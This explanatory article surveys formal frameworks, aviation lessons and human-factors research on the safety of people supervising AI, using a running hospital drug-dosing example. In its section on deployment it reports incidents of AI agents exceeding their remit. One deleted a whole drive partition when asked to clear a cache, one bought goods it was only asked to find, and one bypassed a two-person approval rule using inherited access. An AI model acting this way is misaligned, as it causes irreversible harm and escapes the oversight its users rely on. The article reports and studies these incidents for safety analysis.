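# Formal frameworks for analysing the safety of human–AI interaction

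## What does it mean to analyse human–AI interaction formally?

Human–AI interaction occurs when a person uses, supervises or corrects an AI system and the behaviour of each affects the other. Analysing it formally means describing the person, the machine and their surroundings in mathematically defined terms, then deriving conclusions about safety by rules that someone else can check. A formal framework is a set of such terms and rules. Psychologists, software engineers and control engineers have each built formal frameworks, for different purposes and in different languages.

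In a hypothetical hospital, an AI proposes 1,000 drug doses a day, of which 20 (2%) would harm the patient. A nurse approves or changes each dose. Working unaided, she would catch 90% of harmful doses. If she does as well when reviewing the AI's proposals, she stops 18 of the 20, and two harmful doses reach patients each day.

That sum is a small formal analysis, but it leaves out most of the situation. A fuller one starts with the state, which is everything at a given moment that affects what happens next: the patient's weight and kidney function, the drugs already in the blood, the proposal on the screen, how tired the nurse is and what she believes about the AI. An action is something either party does, such as the AI proposing a dose or the nurse approving or changing it. Neither party has access to the whole state, and the information each receives is called an observation. The AI has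 the patient's record but no measure of the nurse's tiredness, while the nurse sees the proposed dose but perhaps not the lab result behind it.

The arrangement is a closed loop because the machine's output changes what the person does, which changes the machine's next input. An approved dose alters the patient's blood results, and those results feed into tomorrow's proposal. A slower loop runs through the nurse, who may check proposals less closely after a month of good ones. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) describes this drift in people who operate machines, who cut corners and leave less room around obstacles as they gain familiarity.

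A hazard is a condition of the system that has not yet caused harm but can lead to it in unfavourable circumstances, such as a harmful proposal on the screen at the end of a twelve-hour shift. The failure set is the set of states that count as harm. In this example, it contains every state in which a patient has received a harmful dose.

The last piece is a human model, an explicit description of what a person may do, know or get wrong, for use in an analysis. The nurse's 90% is about the crudest human model possible. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) covers richer ones, some for formal proof and others for simulation and execution. Kress-Gazit and colleagues doubt that one model could serve for everybody, because there is no model of a "typical" human in the way that there can be a shared model for robots of one type.

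### The fields involved

Human factors is the study of how people perform as parts of technical systems, and of how to design those systems to suit them. *Core Competencies in Human Factors and Ergonomics (HFE)*, edited by Graf (2021), is the International Ergonomics Association's statement of what its profession must know. It gives the field two aims, human well-being and the performance of the whole system. Specialists ask whether the demands of a job fit the abilities and limits of the people who do it. For the nurse, those demands depend on the staffing rota as much as the screen. Graf notes that no improvement in a machine's feedback will make people work efficiently if their shift system leaves them overtired. Specialists also stress the difference between work as managers imagine it and work as people do it, so a 90% figure taken from a training manual may not describe what happens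 in practice.

The field of human–computer interaction developed around the personal computer in the late 1970s. *Introduction to Human–Computer Interaction* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) quotes its most widely used definition, which a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery wrote in the early 1990s. By that definition, the field covers designing, evaluating and implementing interactive computing systems for human use, and studying the phenomena around them. Researchers ask how people with different goals and abilities can use computers productively, enjoyably and safely, and much of their work involves building systems. In the dose case, a researcher might build three versions of the approval screen and watch nurses use them.

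Formal methods come from computer science and were first developed for systems that didn't include people. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) defines them as mathematically rigorous techniques for specifying, designing, validating and verifying software and hardware. They address a narrow question, whether a formal definition of what a system does satisfies a formal definition of what it should do. A proof covers every possible behaviour of the system as modelled. Testing only samples the possible runs, so it can find a fault but can never show that there are none. When the system includes a person, such as a nurse, the value of a proof depends heavily on how well the model represents that person's behaviour. Formal frameworks can also come from outside formal methods. A probability calculation counts, for example, provided that its terms are defined and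 its steps can be checked.

### What a framework has to do

A framework for safety analysis has four jobs:

1. represent the person, the machine and their surroundings together;
2. say what counts as failure;
3. derive a conclusion from stated assumptions;
4. yield something that a deployment decision can use.

The first three are fairly close to the components that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires of an AI system with a safety guarantee. These are a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or bound that others can audit.

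Representation is hard mainly because the model has to include a person. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and to include too much rather than too little. In the dose case, that means covering the patient's response to each dose and any change in how the nurse checks. An analyst who models the AI in detail but treats the nurse as a fixed 90% filter will miss any harm caused by changes in her behaviour.

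Defining failure is harder than it looks. If the hospital counts only overdoses, a nurse who cuts every dose to zero has a perfect record, even though the patients go untreated. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe the same problem for a self-driving car merging onto a highway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is close, but nobody would accept that on a busy road. They also want failures graded by severity, since a robot that intrudes on someone's personal space does less damage than one that drops an object it was carrying with a person.

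Researchers do not agree on what safety means. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, acknowledges that there is no single concise definition. Some participants took safety to mean that a system stays within permitted states, and others that it withstands attack. Others tied safety to the people affected and to whether a system can explain itself. On that view, a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons is unsafe. For example, an AI that proposed the right dose from the wrong patient's chart would count as unsafe even if nobody was harmed.

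Formality is most useful in derivation, where it exposes the assumptions behind a result. The figure of two harmful doses a day follows from three numbers and some assumptions that the arithmetic hides. The nurse must check as well with the AI as without it. The AI's errors must be no harder to spot than those used to measure her 90% detection rate. She must also never turn any of the day's 980 good doses into a bad one. These are operational assumptions, the conditions under which the safety claim holds, and once they are written down, a hospital can check them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues count making such assumptions explicit among the main benefits of formal models. Nobody can realistically verify a complete human–robot system, so the modeller has to state what the analysis assumes about the person, and the reader can see where the result stops applying.

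To decide whether two harmful doses a day is acceptable, a hospital needs to know how many reach patients now, without the AI, and how serious they are. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and that it should contain numbers so that society can set a limit on, say, how many adverse events of a given size it will accept per year. They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Human–AI interaction is harder to analyse than a bridge, though, because the nurse's checking may well depend on her trust in the AI, while a bridge's strength does not depend on drivers' trust.

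### Guarantees, risk estimates and guidelines

A guarantee is a conclusion that no failure will occur if the assumptions hold. Suppose a hospital's infusion pump refuses any dose above a ceiling that it computes from the patient's weight. If the pump works as specified and the recorded weight is right, the pump won't deliver a dose above the ceiling, even if a nurse approves it. The guarantee doesn't cover a dose below the ceiling that is dangerous because the patient's kidneys are failing.

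A risk estimate is a probability, or a rate based on one. If the nurse has a 10% chance of missing each of 20 harmful doses in a day, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reaches a patient is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Estimates can also come from experience. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and one might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is generous, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without failure about 37% of the time. The inference also stops being valid if other people change their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

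Design guidelines give advice rather than a formal analysis. A widely used set of 18 for human–AI interaction, by Amershi and colleagues, covers what a system should make clear before anyone relies on it and what should happen when it is wrong and as use continues over time. Following them may well help a designer build a safer screen for a nurse who checks AI-suggested doses, but the designer can't use them to calculate how many harmful doses she will miss.

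Researchers use "guarantee" more loosely than this. Dalrymple and colleagues count a proved upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee. It is better to treat it as a risk estimate with a proof, because harm can still occur even when every assumption holds. According to *Science of Safe AI*, worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain for large systems, while probabilistic ones suit uncertain surroundings better but can miss rare events and fail when the inputs shift. Its participants also worried that exaggerated worst cases produce systems so cautious that they become less safe. For example, a pump with too low a dose limit will eventually block a dose that a patient urgently needs.

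### The missing "unified grasp"

In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac (2024) write that "we still lack a unified grasp on human–AI interaction" of the kind that would allow rigorous safety analysis, systematic reduction of risk and reliable deployment at scale. They attribute this gap to a split between two communities. Control engineers have the mathematics to certify a feedback loop, but their models of people are rigid and hand-built. AI researchers have learned rich models of human behaviour from data but lack a mature way to analyse the loop between a system and its users. Bajcsy and Fisac propose modelling the interaction as a game between the AI and a worst-case person. With learned models, they expect this approach to provide statistical assurances rather than hard guarantees for the foreseeable future.

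Bajcsy and Fisac assert the gap more than they document it, but others describe something similar. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had already found very few formal specifications of correct behaviour in human–robot interaction. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) makes a similar complaint about studies of engineers who use AI to help with safety analyses, which report large gains in efficiency but don't formalize the interaction. *Science of Safe AI* still lists as an open question how to define and measure safety when people and machines adapt to each other, though this is weaker corroboration because Bajcsy and Fisac both took part in the workshop. The gap also matters in practice. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude from 695 incidents that the same AI model on the same task can fail differently depending on how its deployers arrange the human's involvement.

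It is less clear what would count as a unified framework. At a minimum, it could mean a shared vocabulary. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) offers one for describing what users are doing when they talk to an AI system. With shared terms, a nurse's manager and a software engineer could tell whether they disagree, but could not derive anything from the terms alone.

On a stronger reading, analysing the interaction formally means describing it with a single mathematical model. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) proposes a very simple one, with a human judgement H, an AI output A, and a rule that combines them into a final decision F. The rule may vary with the situation. In the dose case, H is the nurse's own view of the dose, A is the AI's proposal, and F is the dose the patient gets. The rule covers only a single decision, so it does not capture the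 slow change in the nurse's checking over thousands of decisions.

People also use "framework" for much less than either of these. The framework in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) consists of three design principles, which are guidelines in the terms used above. Its authors call the principles unified because a failure in one spreads to the others, but they have not yet tested them.

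The remaining option is for each field to keep its own models and for all of them to agree on one method of combining their results. Safety engineers already have such methods for hardware. One is the fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. If two independent safeguards each fail at most once in n times, both will fail together at most once in n² times. The figure of two harmful doses a day came from the same kind of multiplication: 2% of proposals are harmful and the nurse misses 10% of those, which gives 0.2%, or two in 1,000. We can multiply the two rates because both are probabilities, but the result is valid only if the nurse is as likely to miss the AI's errors as the wrong doses she was measured on. A real hospital might have a proof about its pump, a measured miss rate for its nurses and a screen designed to good guidelines, but no agreed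 rule for combining the three into one answer.

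## Why is it not enough to test the AI and the person separately?

The estimate of two harmful doses a day combines two separate measurements, and it holds only if the nurse catches this AI's errors as reliably as she caught the errors in her original test. A similar assumption failed in a well-documented case from aviation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. All 346 people on board died. Both aircraft had a new automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds. MCAS followed a simple rule and did not use modern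 AI, but its safety analysis depended on a human response, as in the nurse example.

The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in both accident investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the risk that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted input and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column and would follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and federal guidance allowed them.

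Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, so it rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the design, procedure and training requirements were. The optimistic assumption therefore lowered the standard that the machine had to meet.

Boeing tested its assumptions on pilots in an engineering simulator, where the stabilizer moved as MCAS would move it, the controls became heavier and the nose dropped. But Boeing did not simulate the faults that could trigger MCAS, such as a false sensor reading, so the pilots saw none of the other effects of such a fault.

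In both accidents, the sensor on the captain's side read much higher than the one on the first officer's side, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight. The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air crew faced more than 20 automatic nose-down inputs in six minutes and did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact they seem to have switched it back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

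A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the trim moving by itself, switched it off and completed the flight. According to the NTSB, the crews responded differently on all three flights, and none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions. The agency concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots, and urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to develop robust methods for checking such assumptions. A joint FAA–industry study had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

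The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and examined certification rather than the full causes of the crashes. Still, the gap in the simulator tests is clear, and a hospital could easily leave the same gap in its own tests. A wrong weight in a patient's record might produce a harmful dose proposal and several unrelated alerts at once. If the hospital tests the nurse with the harmful proposal alone, it will probably overestimate how often she catches it.

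### Why separate scores do not determine the team's score

Testing each party realistically would not be enough either. Suppose the nurse judges 100 difficult doses as safe or harmful and gets 20 wrong. The hospital is choosing between two AI checkers that judge the same doses. One gets 10 wrong, all of them among the nurse's 20. The other gets 15 wrong, and the nurse is right about all 15.

On separate scores, the 90% AI is the obvious choice. But the nurse can reach at most 90 correct decisions with it, because on 10 doses both of them have the wrong answer. With the 85% AI she could reach 100, since one of them is right about every dose. (If the errors of the nurse and the 90% AI were independent, only about two would coincide.)

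How close she gets to the maximum depends on what she does when she and the AI disagree. Here are three possible results, all invented:

| | With the 90% AI | With the 85% AI, good overrides | With the 85% AI, poor overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| She rightly overrides the AI | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| She wrongly overrides the AI | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| She rightly gives way | 7 | 15 | 10 |
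| She wrongly gives way | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correct final decisions** | **87** | **92** | **83** |

For the 85% AI, both columns have the same scores for the nurse alone and the AI alone, and the same overlap between their errors, yet the final results differ by nine doses. When the nurse's overrides are poor, the hospital would do better to follow the AI every time.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* gives exact conditions for complementarity, the result that a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone. The starting condition is Agreement: when the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer is the final decision. Given Agreement, the pair achieves complementarity if and only if two further conditions hold:

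- Human Correction: when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
- Algorithmic Correction: when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.

The pair and the AI can differ only where the nurse overrides it. Each right override gains one correct decision relative to the AI alone, and each wrong override loses one. The pair therefore beats the AI exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones, which is the condition called Human Correction. The same reasoning applied to the doses on which she defers to the AI shows that the pair beats the nurse exactly when Algorithmic Correction holds. If the AI is more accurate than the nurse, Human Correction is enough for the pair to beat both, because a pair that beats the AI must also beat the nurse.

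With the 90% AI, Human Correction cannot hold because the nurse is never right on a dose the AI gets wrong. The best she can do is always accept the AI's answer and match its 90 correct doses. With the 85% AI and good overrides, Human Correction holds by 12 to 5 and Algorithmic Correction by 15 to 3, and the pair gets 12 − 5 = 7 more doses right than the AI alone. With the same AI and poor overrides, Algorithmic Correction holds but Human Correction fails by 8 to 10, and the pair gets two fewer doses right than the AI alone.

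The paper applies these conditions to seven sets of clinical data. Clinicians recorded a diagnosis, received advice from an AI (simulated in five of the seven sets) and then made a final decision. Complementarity appeared in three sets, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI before they saw its advice. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and Human Correction failed. In a study of knee scans, for example, radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI 80% and the two together 77%. When the radiologists stuck with their own diagnosis against the AI's advice, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

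The paper attributes these failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. Its own counts don't fit that explanation well. Across the four sets, clinicians deferred to the AI in only 14% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong, but kept their own wrong answer in 66% of the cases where the AI was right. They lost accuracy mostly by ignoring good advice, so automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, cannot be the main cause.

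Errors can also arise when the person and the AI agree, because people sometimes change their answer after an AI has confirmed it. In a set of spinal X-rays, clinicians abandoned 16 answers that both had right and corrected 10 that both had wrong, a net loss of six. For complementarity, in which the pair is more accurate than either alone, the clinicians' right overrides of the AI had to outnumber their wrong ones by more than six, and so did their right decisions to give way to it. The margins were 36 for overrides and 33 for giving way, and the pair reached 88% accuracy, compared with 79% for clinicians alone and 78% for the AI alone.

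The conditions follow from arithmetic, so clinical data can't confirm or refute them. They are useful in practice for identifying what to count, and all of those counts come from joint tests. They also require the person's unaided answer. A nurse who sees the AI's proposal before forming a view never gives one, so her hospital would have to run a special trial to get it. And the conditions treat all errors alike, although missing a tenfold overdose is far worse than needlessly questioning a safe dose.

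### What experiments have found

Complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, seems to be the exception. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, human–AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

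The type of task mattered. When people had to decide between fixed options, as they would when approving a drug dose, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it rests on only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. The difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant.

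Relative ability mattered more. The person and the AI together did better than either alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), the same pattern as in the seven clinical data sets. In one group of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate at two different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying images of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

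Separate scores therefore indicate whether combining the person and the AI is likely to improve or reduce performance. They aren't enough to predict the result for a particular team, because the experimental results varied greatly around these averages.

The experiments from 2020 to 2023 mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a newer meta-analysis by the same researchers, which is restricted to generative AI and updated automatically by AI agents. As of October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. It again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, compare the combination with the better of the two, and removing outliers shrinks that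 shortfall to −0.20. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this could reflect other features of those experiments.

Evidence from medicine is consistent with this but less precise. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, in which human–AI teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone less often than expected. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from 2026, physicians with an AI assistant did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the comparison was too uncertain to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

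These averages may underestimate what people could achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 told participants whether they had been right. Where people received both this feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though zero was still plausible. With explanations but no feedback, it was clearly negative (g = −0.31). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. A nurse at the hospital may never learn which of the doses she approved did harm, so months of experience might teach her little about when to overrule the AI.

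Even if the nurse and the AI together do worse than the AI alone, that does not mean the hospital should remove the nurse. If law or ethics requires a person to approve each dose, the relevant comparison is with a nurse working unaided, and people do better on average with AI than without it. The experiments also measured average performance, so we can infer little from them about rare and severe errors.

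### How deployment changes failures

In an experiment, the researcher decides how the person and the AI will work together. Outside the laboratory, the organization that deploys the system decides this, and incident records give some idea of the consequences. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, two public collections of reported cases of harm or controversy, and sorted them into 12 failure modes. Five occur during the interaction, such as when an agent does more than the user asked. Four concern what happens after something has gone wrong, such as when nobody notices the error or nobody can reverse it. The other three develop over time, such as when permissions stay in place after they are no longer needed.

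They also coded how much the system did without its user. In 453 incidents autonomy was low, meaning the user took part in each step, and in 242 it was high. All 12 modes occurred at both levels, but in different forms. At low autonomy, a failure to repair typically meant that the system repeated a false statement after someone had corrected it. At high autonomy, it could mean that the agent destroyed the means of recovery. One user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear the cache of a single project, and the agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

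Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the system is deployed. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen. If its deployers had allowed it only to report what it found, it would have returned a list. In the dose case, one AI might wait for the nurse's approval, while another programs the pump and notifies her afterwards. If both propose the same doses, they would get the same score in tests of the AI alone, but with the second AI the nurse may learn of an error only after the patient has received the drug.

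An approval step does not guarantee safety. Amazon required two people to sign off changes to its live systems, but its Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues also warn that people may come to approve without looking, and that a long run without trouble can encourage this.

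Incident records can show that a type of failure occurs, but not how often. Nobody knows how many uneventful interactions took place alongside the 695 incidents. Public reports probably over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and they rarely include failures that an organization caught internally. The researchers also checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed about 230 in all. All 23 fit the existing failure modes.

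The comparison between autonomy levels has its own weaknesses. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so some differences may come from newer models or changes in what journalists report. Neither repository records the level of autonomy, whether there was a checkpoint, or how many actions the system took after the last human input, so the researchers had to infer autonomy from news reports. The most important weakness is that they compared different incidents involving different systems. Their conclusion about deployment is plausible, and the examples support it, but a direct test would keep the model and the task fixed and vary only how the model is deployed. Wang and colleagues propose such a test but have not run one.

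### Terms and measures that do not match

Results from different studies are harder to combine than they should be. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research in fields such as healthcare, aviation and energy, and described it as "limited, fragmented, and inconsistent". It found no single term for human–AI interaction, and some terms had several meanings. For instance, it was unclear whether "human–AI teaming" and "human–AI collaboration" referred to the same thing.

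The literature they reviewed named seven factors that influence the interaction:

- the user's characteristics
- the user's perceptions and attitudes
- the user's expectations and experience
- the AI's interface and features
- the AI's output
- how well people can understand or explain the AI
- the setting in which people use it

At least four of the seven involve the user directly or depend on the setting, so testing the AI alone would miss them.

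Measurement is the more serious problem for safety analysis. Bach and colleagues found that researchers most often measured the interaction through users' own reports, such as their trust in the system and attitudes to it. A nurse's trust rating of six out of seven may be useful to a designer, but a hospital needs her miss rate to estimate how many harmful doses will reach patients. More recent research has not solved this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and relied on short-term performance at single tasks, paying less attention to what happened to patients. Most reported benefits from combining people and AI, but without a common definition of effectiveness it is hard to tell how many of those benefits are comparable.

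Agreed terms and measures would help, and they do not require a single formalism. The case for analysing the person and the machine together is strong, but each problem in this section called for a different joint analysis. Boeing needed a simulator session that began with a false sensor reading. A hospital choosing between two AI checkers needs to record what its nurses do each time they disagree with either one. Whoever deploys an autonomous agent needs to know which of the agent's actions nobody could stop or undo. Engineers, psychologists and designers could do this with their existing methods if they test the person and the machine together and state their assumptions in terms the others can check.

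## What has human factors learned about people who supervise machines?

Human–automation interaction is the branch of human factors that studies people who use, supervise or take over from automatic systems. Its researchers started with air traffic control around 1950 and went on to study cockpits, nuclear control rooms, cars and, recently, AI agents. They can explain fairly well why people supervise machines badly, but have had much less success predicting how badly a given person will do it.

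### Dividing the work

In 1951, a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts compared people with machines in a report on air traffic control. They considered people better at noticing faint signals, recognizing patterns, improvising and using judgement. They considered machines better at responding fast, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing several things at once. According to this list, an AI should calculate drug doses and a nurse should judge whether each dose makes sense for the patient. But the list assigns each task to either people or machines, so it doesn't cover tasks in which a machine proposes an action and a person approves it.

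Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank filled that gap in 1978 with ten levels of automation, which they devised for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. In simplified form, the levels are:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
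6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer acts and ignores the person.

The AI is at level 5 if a nurse approves each dose before the patient gets it, and at level 7 if it programs the pump and notifies her afterwards.

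A single number is a poor description of a system that is highly automatic in some respects and manual in others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages and gave each stage its own level. The dose case might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
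| Acquiring information | The AI pulls the patient's weight and lab results from the record | High |
| Analysing it | The AI estimates how quickly the patient will clear the drug | High |
| Deciding | The AI proposes one dose, and the nurse approves or changes it | Middle |
| Acting | The nurse sets the pump by hand | Low |

If the hospital connected the AI to the pump, only the last row would change.

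Researchers later combined stages and levels into a "degree of automation". One system has a higher degree than another if it has higher levels at the same stages, or similar levels at later stages, or both. This definition can't rank every pair of systems. For example, one AI might analyse the patient's data thoroughly and leave the dose to the nurse, while a simpler device does almost no analysis but sets the pump itself. Neither ranks above the other, because nobody has found a way to weigh a level at one stage against a level at another.

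### How supervision goes wrong

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator with the parts they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator then gets less practice but has to take over in rare and difficult moments. For example, a nurse who has approved an AI's doses for a year may be slow to calculate one when the system goes down. The rest of the time, the operator has to watch a machine that nearly always works, a tiring task that people do badly. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automatic systems need more training than before.

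Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness (1995) describes three levels of what a supervisor has to know: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The nurse might see a high creatinine reading, understand that the patient's kidneys are failing, and foresee that the drug will build up in the blood over two days. She can fail at any of the three. An AI that has already analysed the data may spare her the second level, and if its analysis is wrong, she may have no understanding of her own to compare it with.

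How people use the attention that automation frees also matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who turned to other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to watch the road, but those in a highly automated car can look away. The finding is relevant to nurses who supervise machines, because they have many other tasks to turn to.

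Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is relying on it too little, for example by switching off an alarm that has often been false. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how that affects the people involved. These distinctions matter for safety because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. For example, a warning that the AI makes mistakes could reduce misuse but increase disuse.

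Automation bias is a form of misuse that produces two kinds of error. The nurse commits an error of commission if she approves a wrong dose that the AI proposed, and an error of omission if she misses a problem because the AI raised no alert. In one flight-simulator experiment, every pilot who got a false automatic alert to shut down an engine shut it down, though they said in interviews that they wouldn't. Expertise doesn't remove the bias, and in at least one cockpit study a second crew member didn't either, which is discouraging for a hospital that relies on two nurses to check each dose. Studies disagree about the effect of training. Some found that it reduced errors of commission but not omission, while others found that it reduced errors of omission.

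High reliability makes the problem worse. People check an aid less when it is nearly always right, which psychologists call learned carelessness. In the dose case, 49 of every 50 proposals are fine, so the nurse's checks almost never find an error, even though she is there only to catch the rare bad proposal.

The goal is for people to trust a machine as much as it deserves, and John Lee and Katrina See (2004) gave the standard account of this. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Calibration on average isn't enough, so they also asked whether trust follows differences in capability between parts of a system and from one moment to the next. Suppose that 40 of the AI's 1,000 daily doses are for children, and that 12 of those are harmful, along with 8 of the 960 adult doses. The AI is right 98% of the time overall, but only 70% for children and 99.2% for adults. A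 nurse whose trust matches the overall figure will check the children's doses far too lightly.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a hospital can't infer one from the other. A nurse may distrust the AI and still approve everything because she has 30 other jobs to do.

### Better routine performance, worse recovery

All of this suggests that the more the machine does, the better things go on a normal day and the worse they go when the machine fails. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

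Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by results. They treated conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (exactly the same), and averaged it across experiments.

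| Outcome, as automation increased | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after a breakdown | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

So routine performance improved and people reported somewhat less work, but recovery and situation awareness got worse. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance, and the situation awareness result was barely significant.

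The damage seemed greatest at the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action yourself keeps you aware of the situation, and they recommend keeping people involved in decisions wherever recovery is a serious concern. An AI that proposes a dose for a nurse's approval has crossed the boundary, so it would be safer for the AI to display its analysis and let her choose the dose.

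The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors worked on both. Also, an experiment with two conditions yields a tau of +1 whether the better condition was ahead by a little or a lot, so the averages in the table show how consistently automation helped or hurt, but not by how much.

A breakdown in these experiments also meant that the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. For the hospital, this is like a day when the AI is offline. The 20 harmful proposals on an ordinary day are a different problem, because the AI appears to be working. Onnasch and colleagues counted failing to notice bad advice as a loss of situation awareness, and their result for situation awareness was much less certain.

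### The dispute over levels

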